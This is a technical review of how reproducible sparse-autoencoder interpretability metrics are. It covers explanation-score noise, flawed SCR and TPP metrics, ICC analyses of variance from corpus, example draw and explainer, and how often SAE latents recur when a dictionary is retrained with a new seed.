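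Scoring a small sample of latents saves little money. Chanin spent about $30 on language-model calls for the explanation scores in the whole reseed study, which included at least 20 runs of 1,000 latents, so each run cost at most about $1.50.

### Why the audit rejects two metrics

Chanin tested some of the metrics on synthetic activations, where the true features are known, because a metric can be reproducible and still measure the wrong thing. The activations were built from 16,384 random directions, each representing one feature. About two thirds of the features formed hierarchies, in which a specific feature could be active only when its more general parent was. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data, using five architectures at seven sparsity levels, and ranked them by how closely their latents' directions matched the true ones.

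Each SAE had 4,096 latents, so Chanin assumed it would learn roughly the 4,096 most frequent features. A good metric should rank SAEs correctly on tasks that use these features, but not on tasks that use the rarer ones. Sparse probing mostly met this standard. On tasks that combined several learnable features, its rank correlation with the SAEs' true quality reached 0.87 with 16 latents (1 means the same order, and −1 the reverse).

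TPP with ten latents had a correlation of −0.03 on learnable features and 0.42 on the rarer ones, which is the opposite of what it should show. SCR's correlation looked reasonable at 0.65 with ten latents but fell to −0.64 with 500. Chanin also built a perfect SAE from the true features, and SCR with ten latents scored it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

The second test used real activations. Chanin trained four deliberately different SAEs on Gemma-2-2B for 1.5 billion tokens each and saved 28 checkpoints of each. Sparse probing, sae-probes, the explanation score and RAVEL's overall score improved during training. TPP with 50 or more latents got worse for all four SAEs, and SCR with ten latents got worse for two.

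This decline is weaker evidence than the synthetic result, because training might really make some concepts harder to remove. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that larger dictionaries split concepts across more latents, which would lower SCR, and longer training could conceivably do the same. But such splitting can't explain the synthetic result, in which a perfect SAE scores below imperfect ones.

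Noise alone would not have ruled out SCR. Karvonen and colleagues reported that Matryoshka-style SAEs led by 30 to 40 percent on this metric. Their main results used 20 latents, where the CV on the larger Gemma SAE is 3.2 percent, so a gap of about 13 percent would be enough for a single-run comparison. The difference in SCR is probably real, but it is poor evidence that Matryoshka SAEs are better. Chanin did not audit the absorption metric, so the audit does not affect their large advantage there.

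The explanation score did not go through the synthetic test, since random directions have no text to describe. In the training test, Chanin divided the spread between the four SAEs' average scores by the variation between checkpoints, after removing each SAE's overall trend. This ratio was 14.2 for reconstruction error, between 5.4 and 6.6 for sae-probes, and 1.8 for the explanation score. Chanin considers picking a winner from one checkpoint roughly a coin flip when the ratio is this low. Reseeding adds little noise to the explanation score, but the differences it is used to measure are also small.

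### Which latents can enter the sample

Scoring more latents reduces random error but not bias in how a team selects them. SAEBench leaves out dead latents, and Korznikov and colleagues dropped both dead latents and those with an activation frequency below one in a million. Some filtering is unavoidable, because a latent that never activates gives the explainer nothing to describe.

The effect on the average can be larger than the reseed noise. Suppose a filter removes 15 percent of a dictionary, the share of dead latents that Paulo and colleagues found on web text, and the rest average 0.86. If the missing latents counted as 0.71, the score for always answering "no", the average would fall by

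0.15 × (0.86 − 0.71) ≈ 0.02

which is more than five times the SD of 0.004. Whether rare latents would really score that badly is uncertain, and some may respond to one very specific thing that is easy to describe.

*ScopeSAE* (2026) filters more heavily. For each method it compares, it draws 100 latents at random from those that passed tests of activation strength and of how many contexts they appear in. The average score therefore measures only how interpretable the latents that passed are. A method could score well by producing a few excellent latents and many that fail the filter, so the pass rate should be reported with the average.

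*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) scores the 100 most important latents separately from 100 random live ones. On the language model Pythia-1.4B, a modified set-up that the paper calls a bypass raised the average AUC of the most important latents from 0.551 to 0.732. Because all 100 of those latents were scored, a claim about them has no sampling error, but it can't be extended to the rest of the dictionary.

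Repeatedly using the same sample of latents can mislead a team even if the sample is unbiased. On the larger Gemma SAE, Chanin's five runs with the same latents averaged 0.846, with a 95 percent interval of about 0.844 to 0.848 based on their spread. The five runs with new latents averaged 0.839, well below that interval. The fixed sample probably happened to contain slightly more interpretable latents than usual, which can't be detected by rescoring the same latents.

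### The dictionary stayed the same

The reseed test reruns metrics on SAEs that are already trained, so the figure of 0.004 omits the a_d term from the first section and doesn't measure how much the score would change if the SAE were retrained.

Another part of the audit gives limited evidence on this. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each, for 300 million tokens, and scored them at nine checkpoints after a warm-up. Differences between variants accounted for 16 percent of the variance in the explanation score, differences between seeds for 11 percent, and changes between checkpoints for 72 percent. The share for variants exceeded 10 percent in about one in fifty simulations of pure noise, so Chanin treats 16 percent as weak evidence of a real difference. The shares are imprecise because each variant had only three seeds, and the best variant was not the same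 for all three.

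## How much scores change with the examples and the explainer

Chanin's reruns all used the same corpus, explainer and rule for picking examples. Van der Ben and colleagues (ICML 2026) changed these one at a time and tracked the scores of the same latents. They conclude that these choices cause more of the variation in scores than the SAE's architecture does. In their data, individual latents' scores depend heavily on the examples, but the evidence about average scores, which papers usually compare, is weaker. One very large effect probably comes from a flaw in the experiment, and the comparison with architecture mixes two kinds of variation.

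### Five experiments

The study covers SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and the much larger Apertus-8B. Each experiment varied one factor:

- the corpus (the Pile, cleaned web text called C4, Wikipedia, or code from GitHub)
- the draw (five random tens from each latent's top hundred passages, in place of the usual top ten)
- the explainer (Google's Gemini Flash or OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini)
- the wording (the original description or one of three paraphrases)
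- the architecture (a BatchTopK, a Matryoshka or a standard ReLU SAE)

Each corpus was a sample of 10,000 32-token passages. Gemini Flash did all the scoring. Most experiments covered between 160 and 270 latents per model.

### Do latents keep their scores?

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of score variance that comes from lasting differences between latents:

ICC = s_L² / (s_L² + s_W²)

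Here s_L² is the variance between latents, and s_W² is the variance of a single latent's score across conditions. Van der Ben and colleagues call an ICC below 0.5 poor and one of at least 0.75 good.

| What changed | Model | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Pythia | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Corpus | Apertus | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Draw | Pythia | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
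| Draw | Apertus | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| Explainer | Pythia | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Explainer | Apertus | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Wording | Pythia | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| Wording | Apertus | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.85 |

Rewording a description changes scores little, except in fuzzing. Switching explainers changes them more, and using new examples or a new corpus leaves almost no agreement between the old and new scores. Agreement is low for fuzzing partly because its scores differ so little between latents. Fuzzing scores average between 0.51 and 0.57, where 0.5 is chance, so even modest noise obscures the differences.

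People often use scores to pick out the best latents, so the study also compares the top k latents under two conditions, A and B. The Jaccard index is the number of latents in both lists divided by the number in either:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

With N latents in total, the J expected by chance is about k/(2N − k), and the lift is J divided by that value. For the top ten of 239 latents, the J expected by chance is 0.021, which corresponds to 0.4 shared latents. Identical lists would have a lift of 47.

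When only the draw of examples changed, the lift for simulation was 0.82 on Pythia and 0.97 on Apertus, so a latent's place in the top ten was essentially luck. On Pythia, about nine of the top ten detection latents stayed in the top ten when the descriptions were reworded, but only about one did when the explainer was switched, even though the ICC was 0.75. Ties may explain part of this difference. Each detection score is based on yes-or-no answers about ten active and ten inactive passages, so it moves in steps of 0.05 and many latents have the same score.

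### Latent 2208

The simulation score for one Pythia latent varied widely even though its description barely changed. In all five draws, Gemini Flash described latent 2208 as responding to algebraic equations, in nearly the same words. The simulation scores were 0.251, 0.729, 0.498, −0.008 and −0.177. Three of the printed descriptions are identical, and their scores were 0.251, 0.729 and −0.008. The detection score was 0.650 in every draw.

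Van der Ben and colleagues attribute the noise to the passages used for scoring, since the description hardly changed. They also warn against treating similar descriptions as evidence of stable scores. On Pythia, the average cosine similarity between description embeddings was 0.89 across draws and 0.85 across explainers, yet simulation scores were far less stable across draws than across explainers.

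### Five draws, five averages

Averaging over a few hundred latents does not remove most of the noise, because the noise is not independent across latents. On Pythia, five draws gave average simulation scores over 239 latents of 0.206, 0.273, 0.522, 0.081 and −0.124. The standard deviation of these averages is 0.24, while the usual standard error of each is only 0.014 to 0.022. A team that used only the third draw would report a 95 percent interval of about 0.49 to 0.55, while one that used only the fifth would report −0.15 to −0.10.

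The next table makes the same comparison for all four scores, using the published averages and standard deviations.

| Score | Pythia: SD of the five averages | Pythia: usual standard error | Apertus: SD of the five averages | Apertus: usual standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.24 | 0.017 | 0.21 | 0.022 |
| Purity | 0.13 | 0.010 | 0.13 | 0.013 |
| Detection | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
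| Fuzzing | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

For simulation on Pythia, the usual standard error is too small by a factor of about 14. Five draws give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, but the factor would still be about 8 if the true value were 0.6 times the estimate, the low end of Chanin's range for five runs.

Detection and fuzzing do not have this problem. The Pythia result for detection is consistent with Chanin's reruns with fixed latents, where the SD was 0.003 for 1,000 latents. That would be 0.006 for 239 latents, close to the 0.007 for Pythia, although the two scores are on slightly different scales.

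Chance variation that was independent across latents cannot explain the simulation result, because it would make the averages vary by only about 0.02. Something raised or lowered most latents' scores together. For example, latent 2208's score was within 0.09 of the draw's average in four of the five draws, so other latents shared much of its wide variation.

The two language models also have different SAEs and latents, yet their five simulation averages are in the same order and have a correlation of 0.995. The purity averages are also in the same order on both models. The most likely cause is the random seed. If the code used the same seed for every latent, each draw would take passages from the same positions in every latent's top-hundred list, such as the 3rd, 18th and 40th, and show those passages in the same order. That shared order could then push every latent's correlation in the same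 direction, for example if the scorer tended to rate earlier passages higher. The published description of the draws doesn't cover seeding, so this is a guess.

If the guess is right, giving each latent its own seed would turn the shared movement into independent noise, and the SD of 0.24 would fall to about 0.02. The factor of 14 would then reflect an avoidable flaw rather than unavoidable variation in simulation scores. But any pipeline that reuses one seed across latents could have the same flaw, and its standard error over latents would not reveal it.

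### The gap between top-ten and random examples

All five averages are far below the 0.705 that van der Ben and colleagues obtained on Pythia from the ten strongest passages. A team that always uses the top ten gets the same passages every time from a fixed corpus sample, so 0.24 isn't the right error bar for 0.705. Estimating the right one would require repeating the measurement with a fresh sample of 10,000 passages from the Pile, but the study sampled each corpus only once.

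The drop from 0.705 may have occurred because some latents had too few activating passages. In the corpus experiment, 115 of the 258 Pythia latents had fewer than ten activating passages in the Pile sample. If the latents in the draw experiment were similar, many of them could not have had a hundred, so their pools must have been smaller or contained inactive passages. A description written from mostly inactive passages is unlikely to be good.

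### Why an ICC can fall below zero

An estimated share of variance can be negative, even though the true share cannot. The shared movement explains the negative estimates for simulation better than Van der Ben and colleagues' interpretation that the rankings are "less consistent than chance".

For the draws, the study used the one-way ICC, which assumes that nothing shifts all latents at once. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, show what the formula estimates when that assumption fails. With k draws, a shared shift of variance s_C² and remaining noise of variance s_R², it gives approximately

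(s_L² − s_C²/k) / (s_L² + s_C² + s_R² − s_C²/k)

The estimate falls below zero when s_C² is more than k times s_L². Liljequist and colleagues advise against using the one-way ICC in that situation. They recommend two others: an agreement ICC, which counts the shift as error, and a consistency ICC, which ignores it:

consistency ICC = s_L² / (s_L² + s_R²)

The published figures for simulation on Pythia imply that s_L² is about 0.009, s_C² about 0.057 and s_R² about 0.064. The shift, s_C², is more than six times s_L², enough to make the estimate negative with five draws. Without the shift, the ICC is still only 0.12, and on Apertus it is 0.04. The lifts near 1 are consistent with this, since moving every latent's score by the same amount doesn't change the ranking. Individual simulation scores would therefore be unreliable even without the shift. To reach an ICC of 0.75 on Pythia, a team would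 have to average about 21 draws per latent.

A negative estimate can also arise when the things being rated hardly differ. *Systematic Scoring Differences in Large Language Model–Based Clinical Benchmarking Reveal Evaluator-Dependent Divergence* reports ICCs as low as −0.149 between two AI raters of medical answers. It explains that a negative value means the analysis found no consistent differences between cases, not that the raters agreed less than chance would predict.

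### Too few points per correlation

If the scorer made one prediction per passage, as the printed prompt specifies, each simulation score is based on very few data points and would be noisy. When the true correlation is near zero, an estimate from n independent points has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 1), or 0.33 for ten passages and 0.23 for twenty. With one point for each of the 320 tokens in ten passages, it would be 0.06.

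The noise left after removing the shared shift has a standard deviation of √0.064, or about 0.25, which is what scoring by passage would produce. Tokens in the same passage are not independent, so 0.06 is too low for token-level scoring, but probably not by a factor of four. The instability may therefore come from this version of simulation and not from the token-level method that OpenAI introduced.

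### What the variance percentages compare

To compare all the factors, van der Ben and colleagues use the additive model mentioned in the first section, known as a random-effects model, in which differences between latents are one source of variance among several. They report these percentages, which also include wording:

| Score | Model | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Wording | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
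| Simulation | Pythia | 38 | 50 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Simulation | Apertus | 39 | 47 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Detection | Pythia | 60 | 20 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| Detection | Apertus | 46 | 17 | 9 | 13 | 15 |
| Fuzzing | Pythia | 48 | 11 | 11 | 29 | 0 |
| Fuzzing | Apertus | 29 | 8 | 6 | 57 | 0 |
| Purity | Pythia | 24 | 63 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Purity | Apertus | 23 | 62 | 9 | 5 | 1 |

The main text gives somewhat different numbers, such as 59 percent instead of 50 for the draw in simulation on Pythia. These differences don't affect the paper's conclusion.

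A single pipeline factor has a larger share of the variance than architecture in 30 of the 32 possible comparisons. The exceptions are explainer and wording for detection on Apertus. Comparing the factors one at a time matters because the headline comparison sets the sum of all four against architecture alone, which looks unfair.

A more serious problem is that the table's percentages can't be shares of the total variance, although the paper describes them that way. Each row adds up to about 100, which leaves nothing for differences between latents. Yet the ICC of 0.93 for rewording means that latents account for most of the variance in at least one experiment.

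The published ICCs and standard deviations suggest that the printed percentages are each source's share of a sum of variances. For simulation on Pythia, the variance within individual latents is about 0.107 in the corpus experiment, 0.120 in the draw experiment and 0.014 in each of the explainer and wording experiments. The variance between the three architectures' averages is 0.006. Dividing each of these by their sum gives 41, 46, 5, 5 and 2 percent, close to the printed 38, 50, 5, 4 and 2. The match is rougher for some other scores. For detection on Pythia, for example, the explainer's share comes out at 4 percent instead of the printed 11.

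If this reconstruction is right, the pipeline percentages describe changes in individual latents' scores, while the architecture percentage describes a difference between average scores. The architecture figure could hardly include changes in individual latents, because a BatchTopK latent has no counterpart in the Matryoshka SAE. But individual changes mostly cancel out when averaged over hundreds of latents, so for comparing averages, architecture matters more than the table suggests.

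Comparing averages with averages gives a different result. For simulation on Pythia, the standard deviation of the averages is 0.077 across architectures, 0.060 across corpora, 0.017 across wordings and 0.009 across explainers. Only the standard deviation across draws, 0.24, is larger than the one across architectures, and the draws probably have a seeding problem.

### One configuration, two results

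The architecture figures have other problems besides each coming from a single training run. The Apertus SAEs differ in more than architecture. The Matryoshka SAE has 51,200 latents while the others have 65,536, and the three trained for different numbers of steps. The published sparsity figures imply that the standard SAE has about 4,000 active latents per token, compared with 160 for BatchTopK.

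Van der Ben and colleagues measure the differences between architectures on Apertus with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, and call 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Their average detection scores are 0.700 for BatchTopK and 0.619 for Matryoshka, which gives a d of about 0.7, yet they describe all the differences as small.

Even that gap may have nothing to do with architecture, because BatchTopK's scores changed enough between the architecture and explainer experiments to produce all of it. The explainer experiment also scored the BatchTopK SAE on the Pile, with the top ten passages and Gemini Flash as explainer. Its average detection score was 0.617, almost the same as the Matryoshka SAE's. Its average simulation score was 0.508 in the architecture experiment and 0.672 in the explainer experiment, against 0.675 for Matryoshka.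 Sampling error over some 250 latents is far too small to explain these changes, so something else must have differed between the experiments, perhaps how many latents with few activating passages each one included.

### Strongest, random or stratified examples

Paulo and colleagues varied how the explainer's examples were chosen while keeping the test the same. For more than 500 latents, they tested each description on 100 inactive passages and 100 active ones, ten from each tenth of the activation range.

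| Examples shown to the explainer | Median fuzzing score | Median detection score |
|---|---|---|
| The strongest | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Random active passages | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Equal numbers from each level of activation (stratified) | 0.77 | 0.74 |

These differences are much smaller than the drop of about 0.5 in the draw experiment, where the test passages also changed. This supports van der Ben and colleagues' view that the test passages, not the descriptions, cause most of the instability.

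Descriptions based on the strongest examples were better at ruling out inactive passages but missed more of the weakly active ones. Paulo and colleagues point out that testing only on the strongest passages would hide this weakness. A third type of score, which ranks passages by how similar their embeddings are to the description's, reversed the order. Its median was 0.70 for the strongest examples, 0.68 for stratified ones and 0.66 for random ones. The best rule for choosing examples therefore depends on the test, and readers can't see this in a paper that reports only one combination of rule and test.

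The number of examples has a similar effect. The median detection score rose from 0.71 with 10 examples to 0.74 with 40, then fell to 0.73 with 60. If one team used 10 examples and another used 40, they could therefore find a gap of 0.03 between identical SAEs, and scoring more latents would not remove it.

### Corpora and real differences between texts

A low ICC across corpora can reflect real differences between the corpora rather than noisy scores. For example, a latent for assembly language should score badly on Wikipedia. Van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge this but note that the Pile and C4 are both general web text, and that the top-ten lists for simulation still overlapped less than chance would predict. Each corpus was sampled only once, so that result combines the difference between the corpora with chance variation in which passages were sampled.

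The description can also change while the score stays about the same. Apertus latent 63699 had simulation scores between 0.68 and 0.82 on all four corpora, but its description on the Pile was about headings and titles, on C4 about physical properties, on Wikipedia about the attribution of statements, and on GitHub about assembly code. A team could therefore reproduce the score on a new corpus and still get a very different description of what the latent does.

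The explainer described Pythia latent 7223 in terms of diseases and bacteria on three corpora and computer viruses on the fourth. This case is more reassuring because the descriptions together suggest a broader concept of infection that the explainer did not identify from any single corpus.

### A different explainer, or the same one again

Switching between Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini as the explainer changed the average simulation score by only 0.013 on Pythia and 0.037 on Apertus. Van der Ben and colleagues chose these models for their similar capability, so the result is weak evidence about explainers in general. Paulo and colleagues compared a wider range, and scores rose with capability up to a point, then levelled off. The median detection score was 0.70 for descriptions by Llama 3.1 8B, 0.74 for the 70B version, 0.75 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.74 for people, who described only 100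 latents.

Scores also depend on what the explainer was trained to do. Puri and colleagues examined descriptions from a model that other researchers had tuned to do well on simulation. Many of the descriptions had high simulation scores but low purity, and the tenth with the highest simulation scores had even lower purity.

Language models usually pick each word at random from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how much the choice varies. At a nonzero temperature, the same explainer model can describe the same ten passages differently on a second attempt. Comparing different explainers doesn't measure this variation, and none of the studies discussed here isolates its effect on scores.

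In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected three descriptions of each of 16,384 latents, using a different explainer for each rather than rerunning the same one. They treat agreement between the descriptions as a sign of reliability, much as social scientists compare the judgments of several people coding the same interviews. They also check the descriptions with several scores, because explainers can share biases. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* removes the randomness in generating descriptions by always taking the most likely next word. That makes each description repeatable, but it doesn't show how different an equally reasonable description would have been.

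The paraphrase experiment covers only part of this variation, because the paraphraser was told to keep the meaning, whereas the explainer might describe a different pattern if run again. The choice of paraphraser also affects the results. On Pythia, switching from Gemini Flash to GPT-4o-mini lowered the ICC for purity from 0.65 to 0.46, but raised it slightly for detection.

Chanin's reruns with fixed latents give a rough upper limit on how much the explainer affects scores. An SD of 0.003 for an average over 1,000 latents implies noise of about 0.095 per latent from the explainer, the scorer and the test passages together. The 14-passage test alone should produce about 0.09, which leaves little for the explainer to add. On the larger Gemma SAE, the total noise per latent was only about 0.06. The SDs have only one significant digit, so these figures can rule out a large effect but are too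 imprecise to measure a small one.

A team could measure the noise from the explainer directly by having one explainer describe the same examples five times for each of 200 latents, then scoring every description twice on fresh passages. To estimate the noise, the team would take the variance between a latent's five average scores and subtract half the variance between repeated scorings of the same description. At the prices Paulo and colleagues give for Llama 3.1 70B, the 1,000 descriptions would cost about 20 cents and the 2,000 scorings about $12.

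### A stability check and a checklist

Van der Ben and colleagues propose that researchers run a Stability Check before interpreting differences between scores. The researcher repeats the scoring with one factor changed, by default the draw, and calculates the ICC and the top-k lift. Scores pass if the ICC is at least 0.5 and the lift is at least 2.

The lift threshold is very lenient. With 239 latents, a lift of 2 means that two top-ten lists share fewer than one latent on average. Anyone selecting latents for further study would want a much higher threshold.

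The ICC threshold can be too strict for comparing averages. Detection on Apertus has an ICC of 0.07 across draws, far below the threshold, yet its average stayed between 0.599 and 0.604 in all five draws. A dictionary can also fall below the threshold simply because its latents are all about equally interpretable. A researcher who wants to compare two SAEs needs the spread of the average across draws, which the same reruns already provide. Reporting both the agreement and the consistency ICC, as Liljequist and colleagues recommend, would also have revealed the shared shift in simulation scores.

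A separate Minimum Reporting Checklist includes the corpus and its size, the number of examples and how they were selected, the number of draws, the explainer's name and version, and at least one measure of stability. It omits the scorer, although Paulo and colleagues found that replacing Llama 3.1 70B with the 8B version as scorer lowered median detection from 0.74 to 0.70 on the same descriptions. Puri and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini agreed with GPT-4o on 93 percent of the passages that GPT-4o rated as not expressing a concept, but on only 79 percent of those it rated as clearly expressing one. The checklist also omits the temperature and whether latents share a random seed, so even if a paper reported every item, readers couldn't detect the problem that probably affected the draw experiment.

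## How many latents return when the dictionary is retrained

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained two dictionaries, both TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents, on the output of a feedforward layer in the middle of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens of the Pile in the same order for both and changed only the seed for the starting weights. By the paper's definition, the two dictionaries shared 42 percent of their latents.

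The first version of the paper, Paulo and Belrose (2025), reports the same headline figures. It calls latents without a counterpart "orphans", while the later version calls them "unpaired". It also suggests that close to 60 percent of learned features could depend on the seed, a remark the later version omits.

### Matching latents one to one

An SAE's latents have no natural order. Shuffling them doesn't change the function the SAE computes, as long as each latent's encoder and decoder weights move together. Two training runs could therefore learn the same directions but number them differently, so it makes no sense to compare latent 500 in one run with latent 500 in the other.

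One way to match latents is to pair each with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, but several latents can then share a partner. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*, a study of GPT-2 small, used this method to compare a dictionary of 12,288 latents with one of 3,072. It found a match for 25.56 percent of the larger dictionary's latents. That is about 3,141 latents, more than the smaller dictionary contains, so some of them must share a partner.

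Paulo and Belrose instead use the Hungarian algorithm, which gives every latent its own partner. It finds the one-to-one pairing π that maximises the total cosine similarity

Σ_i cos(d_i, d′_π(i))

where d_i is the direction of latent i in the first dictionary and d′_π(i) is its partner's direction in the second. Suppose latent A1 has a similarity of 0.9 with B1 and 0.8 with B2, while A2 has 0.8 with B1 and 0.1 with B2. Both A latents are closest to B1. Pairing A1 with B1 leaves A2 with B2, for a total of 1.0, while the other pairing totals 1.6, so the algorithm chooses the second.

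With thousands of latents, there are too many pairings to try them all. The algorithm gives each latent in both dictionaries a number, so that the numbers of any two possible partners add up to at least their similarity. The sum of all these numbers is an upper limit on the total similarity of any pairing. The algorithm lowers that limit until some complete pairing reaches it, which proves that no other pairing is better. This still takes a lot of time and memory for large dictionaries. EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and Belrose work, reported in an earlier blog post about the same project that matching 131,000 latents took eight hours and over 300 gigabytes of memory.

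Each latent has an encoder direction, which determines which activations it responds to, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. The two start out the same but can diverge during training, so Paulo and Belrose run the algorithm once on each. They count a latent as shared if it gets the same partner both times and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7.

They describe this double test as conservative. It counts fewer latents as shared, which lowers the headline overlap. The choice of matching algorithm matters much less. Paulo and Belrose found almost the same overlap with nearest neighbours, and when Gerasimov and colleagues tried both methods, the two sets of matched latents had a Jaccard index of 0.978.

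### From two dictionaries to nine

The similarities between partners form two clusters. The average similarity is 0.72 when the encoder and decoder agree on the partner and 0.33 when they disagree.

The 42 percent figure comes from a single pair of dictionaries. With 32,768 latents, the usual standard error for a percentage would be only 0.3 points, which is far too small to explain why EleutherAI's blog post gives 53 percent for what appears to be the same set-up and rule. The difference could come from a different pair of seeds or a change in the analysis code.

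Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs with new seeds, for a total of nine. On average, about 35 percent of a dictionary's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 58 percent chance of going unmatched in each comparison, independent of the other comparisons, only about 1 percent (0.58⁸) would have gone unmatched in all eight. Latents must therefore differ greatly in how likely they are to return. If the average overlap across all pairs is also 42 percent, the 65 percent of latents that returned at least once did so in about two thirds of comparisons on average (0.42/0.65).

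The share of latents found in only one dictionary fell slowly as Paulo and Belrose added seeds, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline much better than one that keeps falling towards zero. Nine dictionaries are too few to show where the share would level off.

Latents that activate often were the most likely to have a counterpart in all eight other dictionaries, and the rarest were the most likely to have none. But many unmatched latents activate more often than the typical shared one.

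For the largest model in the study, Llama 3 8B, the overlap between two SAEs with 131,000 latents was 30 percent.

### Width, sparsity and training length

Larger dictionaries share a smaller fraction of their latents across retraining runs. Paulo and Belrose found this on Pythia-160M while holding the other settings fixed, and other studies found the same across a wide range of sizes. At the small end, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) trained a 15-latent SAE five times, and on average 14 latents matched. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared three larger sizes, and *FaithfulSAE* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) compared seeds on several language models.

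| Study | Language model | Latents | Share matched across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* | ORZ-7B | 15 | 93% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | Gemini | 512 | 92% |
| | | 4,096 | 87% |
| | | 32,768 | 55% |
| *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* | GPT-2 small | 3,072 | 83% |
| | | 6,144 | 66% |
| | | 12,288 | 55% |
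| Cho and colleagues | GPT-2 small | 12,288 | 52–54% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 16,384 | 9–11% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 30% |

The studies used different matching rules, so trends within each study are more informative than comparisons between studies. Within a study, more than width may have changed. For example, the largest Gemini SAE used 64 active latents per token, while the two smaller ones used 32.

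Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as TopK SAEs use more active latents. Longer training raises overlap. Cho and colleagues trained their SAEs on just 150 million tokens, which may explain why they found such low overlap on Llama 3.1 8B. Their overlap was low even though their dictionaries were an eighth the size of Paulo and Belrose's and their rule was more lenient, using only the decoder. But even after 10 billion tokens, about 8 percent of latents almost never returned in Gerasimov and colleagues' main set-up.

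The choice of layer has a smaller effect. On Pythia-160M, overlap was nearly constant across the middle layers and lower in the early and last layers.

The activation function matters more. On GPT-2, ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty (the ‖h‖₁ term in the first section) shared more latents than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. This helps explain why earlier studies of smaller ReLU dictionaries had reported overlaps above 90 percent. But choosing ReLU for its stability would mean worse reconstruction. With just over 60 active latents per token, Gerasimov and colleagues' ReLU SAE explained 83 percent of the variance, compared with 89 percent for TopK.

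### High scores without a counterpart

Paulo and Belrose also described the latents of two of the Pythia dictionaries and scored each description on 100 passages where the latent was active and 100 where it was inactive. The average score was 0.72, and the middle half of the latents scored between 0.62 and 0.80. Latents that appeared in more dictionaries had higher scores on average, but many that appeared in only one also scored highly. The table gives the paper's examples, with detection scores in brackets.

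| Similarity of the pair | Latent in the first dictionary | Its partner in the second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations (0.865) | Characters inside longer words, often not in English (0.56) |
| 0.27 | Definite articles and other common words in legal and formal text (0.91) | Punctuation and short linking words (0.46) |
| 0.44 | Abbreviated places and institutions in legal citations (0.85) | Punctuation (0.49) |
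| 0.75 | Percent signs (0.95) | Percent signs (0.97) |
| 0.97 | Adverbs of frequency, such as "often" (0.94) | Adverbs of frequency (0.99) |

Paulo and Belrose deliberately chose extreme cases for the first three pairs, looking for a high score in the first dictionary and a low one in the second. These pairs show that well-explained latents can lack a counterpart, but not how common this is.

Scoring uses only one dictionary, so repeating it with new passages or another explainer can't show whether a latent would return after retraining. The error bar on a named latent's score could be tiny even if the next training run produced no similar latent. If a paper discussed ten latents picked at random from the first Pythia dictionary, about six would have no counterpart in the second. Latents with high scores would be more likely to have one, but Paulo and Belrose don't report how much more likely.

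The average score could stay the same after retraining even if every latent changed, as long as the new latents were as easy to describe as the old ones. Whether the average is reproducible therefore can't be inferred from the overlap, or vice versa. In the first section's model, overlap does not measure s_D, the spread of average scores between dictionaries.

### Changing the training text

Paulo and Belrose trained both SAEs on identical batches, so the 42 percent figure does not include variation from the training sample. A team repeating the work from scratch would probably draw its own sample of text, or at least shuffle the same text differently.

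*SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* suggests that changing the training text can alter an SAE's latents more than changing the seed. It trained TopK SAEs with 12,288 latents on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. About 55 percent of latents matched when only the seed changed. Across corpora, 29 percent matched between two large collections, the Pile and RedPajama, 24 percent between RedPajama and OpenWebText, and 6 percent between RedPajama and TinyStories, a set of simple synthetic stories. The SAEs for the Pile and RedPajama used the same seed, which should have made matching easier. The study acknowledges that its nearest-neighbour rule may also have inflated these figures.

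Replacing the Pile with TinyStories is a much bigger change than drawing a new sample from the Pile. In the first section's terms, the choice of corpus is a researcher's decision, while the sample is due to chance. Neither study isolates the effect of the sample. To measure it, a team could train a second dictionary with the same seed on another 8 billion tokens from the same corpus, then match its latents to the original's. A further run with both a new sample and a new seed would show how many latents an independent team should expect to recover.

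The training text can also change how much the seed matters. Cho and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-2.8B using several datasets, with two seeds for each. The overlap between seeds was 29 percent when the SAEs trained on text generated by Pythia itself, 22 percent on two collections of instructions and responses, and 13 percent on a third collection, FLAN. They attribute the lower figures to text that differs from Pythia's training data. With only one pair of seeds per dataset, the differences include some chance variation. On GPT-2, the choice between two ordinary web corpora made little difference.

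### The shared seed in Gemma Scope

Few teams can afford to train hundreds of SAEs, so many rely on public collections. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection that covers every layer of two Gemma 2 models and some layers of a third. Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind interpretability team that every SAE in it started from the same random seed, so comparing these SAEs cannot show how much a dictionary changes with the seed.

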